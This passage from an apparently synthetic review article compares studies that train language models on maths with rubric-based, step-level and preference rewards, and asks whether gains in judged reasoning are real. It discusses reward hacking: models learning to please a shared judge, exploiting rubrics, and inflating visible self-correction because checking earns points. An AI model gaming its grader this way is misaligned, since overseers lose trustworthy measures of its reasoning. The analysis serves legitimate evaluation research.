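Mang and colleagues designed a reward to discourage the flaws in their list, including miracle steps, in which the right expression appears with no derivation. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem. The schemes give points for evidence that a solution has checked its conditions, covered all cases and connected its steps, and they are meant to accept any valid method. Gemini then used them to score sample solutions, and a 4-billion-parameter grading model learned to reproduce its scores. The grading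 model supplied the reward for training Qwen3-4B.

After training on final answers alone, the model found at least one right answer in 1,024 attempts on 58% of the 2024 AIME problems, or 26.7% when Gemini also had to approve the reasoning. With the rubric reward, the figures were about 84% and 62.6%. The rise from 58% to about 84% can be measured without a judge and shows that the model became better at finding right answers. The evidence on whether its reasoning improved as much relies on Gemini's judgments.

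Solutions with miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and those with unchecked conditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer increased from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer, more detailed solutions, which leave more room for small slips. In one example, the rubric-trained model solved a problem correctly, then miscalculated a point while checking its answer.

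These counts include only solutions that lost marks under Gemini's rubric scoring, so they leave out flawed solutions with perfect scores. A model that had learned to exploit the rubrics would produce exactly those solutions. The grading model's top score didn't guarantee sound reasoning either, since 17.6% of the right-answer solutions that received it were false positives.

### Rewarding individual steps with rubrics

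Xie and colleagues used rubrics to reward individual steps. GPT-5 compared right and wrong solutions to each training problem and listed steps that a solution should contain, mistakes to avoid and optional good ideas. During training, a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, identified which rubric items applied to a solution and the step each one concerned.

The researchers add up the points for each step and compare the total with the same-numbered step in the model's other attempts. The result affects only the text of that step:

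training signal for a step = the attempt's relative success on the answer + the step's relative rubric score

A good step in a failed attempt can therefore get some credit, and a bad step in a successful one can lose some.

They compared this with an earlier method, Rubrics as Rewards, which gives each solution a single overall score. An LLM judge then checked the steps in each model's solutions to the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, with one attempt per problem.

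| Qwen3-8B | Right answers | Correct steps | Right answers with only correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 of 30 | 60.8% | 4 of 4 |
| One rubric score per solution | 12 of 29 | 80.8% | 10 of 12 |
| Rubric scores for each step | 14 of 30 | 85.2% | 14 of 14 |

(The researchers excluded one solution in the second row because they couldn't separate its steps.)

The rise from 60.8% to 85.2% came partly from the trained model solving more problems. It doesn't show that right answers became more trustworthy, because all four of the untrained model's right answers also had only correct steps. The paper states that only the step-level method had this property, but its table contradicts this. The table also doesn't include a model trained on final answers alone, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the rubrics.

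The judge's instructions also favoured high scores. The judge had to assume that all the earlier steps were correct, so it could pass a step that followed logically from a false statement. The instructions didn't mention missing steps.

The evidence on final answers is stronger. Across six benchmarks, average accuracy was 72.5% with step-level rubric rewards, 69.0% with one rubric score per solution and 67.3% with the best answer-only method. Accuracy was still 71.0% when a 4-billion-parameter judge replaced GPT-OSS-20B, so the gain doesn't depend on a strong judge.

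The November 2026 version of the paper also reports results for a 32-billion-parameter model. Its average accuracy was 75.8% when trained with step-level rewards, compared with 73.1% when trained with one rubric score per solution. Nearly all of the gain came from two of the six benchmarks, and on the other four it was less than one percentage point. It is unclear how much step-level rewards would help much larger models.

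Xie and colleagues say that giving each solution a single rubric score encourages models to correct themselves repeatedly, because visible checking earns points. The model trained this way averaged 25.4 self-correction phrases per solution, compared with 0.9 before training and 14.8 with step-level rewards. It got stuck repeating itself in 48.1% of solutions, compared with 26.5% with step-level rewards. But the untrained model did so in 56.8%, so the rubric reward seems to have changed the kind of repetition rather than caused it.

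### Preference training for a model with a code interpreter

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to rely less on its code interpreter. They used *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of solutions to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

GPT-4.1 wrote the preferred solutions with an added instruction to treat code only as hints, an instruction that had little effect on its own. To make the rejected solutions, the same model rewrote the two longest passages that followed code, leaving out derivations and relying on phrases such as "the computation suggests". Both solutions in a pair had the same right final answer and the same intermediate results, so the model being trained couldn't learn to prefer one because its answer was right.

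| GPT-4.1 | Final-answer accuracy | Miss rate | Win rate against the untrained version with tools | PRM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 24.6% | 48.1% | 54.4% | 88.6% |
| With tools | 27.0% | 49.9% | – | 85.9% |
| With tools and the added instruction | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9% |
| With tools, after preference training | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3% |

The trained version's win rate is clearly above 50%, even if the comparison covered only the roughly 270 problems that the untrained version answered correctly. The miss rate also improved, and accuracy hardly changed. But PRM accuracy fell by 2.6 points, which would normally mean that more solutions contained invalid steps.

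Both results could be correct. A solution that shows more of the derivation leaves out fewer reference steps but has more steps that could be wrong. Mang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their rubric-trained model, which wrote more detailed solutions with more harmless errors.

The PRM could also be penalising longer solutions. If it wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, three extra steps per solution would explain the whole fall, even with no new errors. Comparing the number of steps before and after training would be an easy test.

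Another possibility is that the model learned to imitate the preferred solutions, which came from the version with the added instruction. That version's PRM accuracy was almost the same, at 82.9%. But imitation doesn't easily explain the lower miss rate, since that version still missed 49.4% of the reference steps.

GPT-5 produced both of the measures that improved, and its judgments may partly reflect wording. The rejected solutions were full of remarks about numerical checks, so the trained model may have learned to avoid such remarks. GPT-5 could then prefer the trained model's solutions even where the derivation was no more complete. Having people read these solutions would be the best way to tell whether the derivations improved or only the wording changed, but Fatahi Bayat and colleagues don't report doing this.

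### When the reward and the test share a judge

If the same judge supplies the reward and measures the result, a better score may mean only that the model has learned to write solutions that the judge rates highly. Suppose 40% of a model's right answers have flawed reasoning and the judge detects 80% of these cases, so the measured rate of flawed reasoning is 32%. After training, 40% are still flawed, but the errors are subtler and the judge detects only half of the cases. The measured rate falls to 20%, although the reasoning has not improved.

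An earlier test of the judge can't rule this out, because training may change the kinds of errors the model makes. Experts need to grade solutions from both the trained model and the one it is compared with. Using a different judge also helps, but less if it is from the same model family as the first or misses the same errors.

The next table shows how far each study separated the reward from the test of reasoning.

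| Study | Source of the training signal | Judge of the trained model's reasoning | Human check of the gain in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Correctness* | Answer check, with a Qwen PRM as filter | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None reported |
| Mang and colleagues | Small model trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes, with a small difference |
| Xie and colleagues | Answer check and GPT-OSS-20B, with GPT-5's rubrics | A separate LLM judge | None reported |
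| Fatahi Bayat and colleagues | Solution pairs written by GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 and a PRM | None reported |

In the work by Xie and colleagues, two of the researchers agreed with the training judge on 89.3% of 664 rubric decisions, and on the relevant step 80.7% of the time. This supports the quality of the reward, but it doesn't confirm the 85.2% step accuracy.

The study by Mang and colleagues is the most circular of the four, since Gemini wrote the rubrics, provided the scores and verified the results. It is also the only one in which people graded solutions from both models. The graders found flawed reasoning in 33% of the rubric-trained model's right answers (153 of 457) and 38% of those from the model trained on final answers (152 of 403). That difference is within the margin of error and much smaller than one might expect from the fall in miracle steps.

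The human labels give no sign that rubric training taught the model to fool Gemini, which accepted only one of its 153 flawed solutions, compared with eight of the other model's 152. The rubric-trained model also produced more solutions that people considered sound, 304 against 251. If both models made the same number of attempts, it was better at solving problems with sound reasoning, even though a similar share of its right answers had flaws.

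*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that the risk grows when the judge learns alongside the model. The two may adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stops improving or gets worse. The paper recommends evaluating the feedback's reliability separately from the model's ability. The rubric study avoided this problem by keeping the grading model fixed during training, but a fixed grader may undervalue valid methods that the model discovers later.
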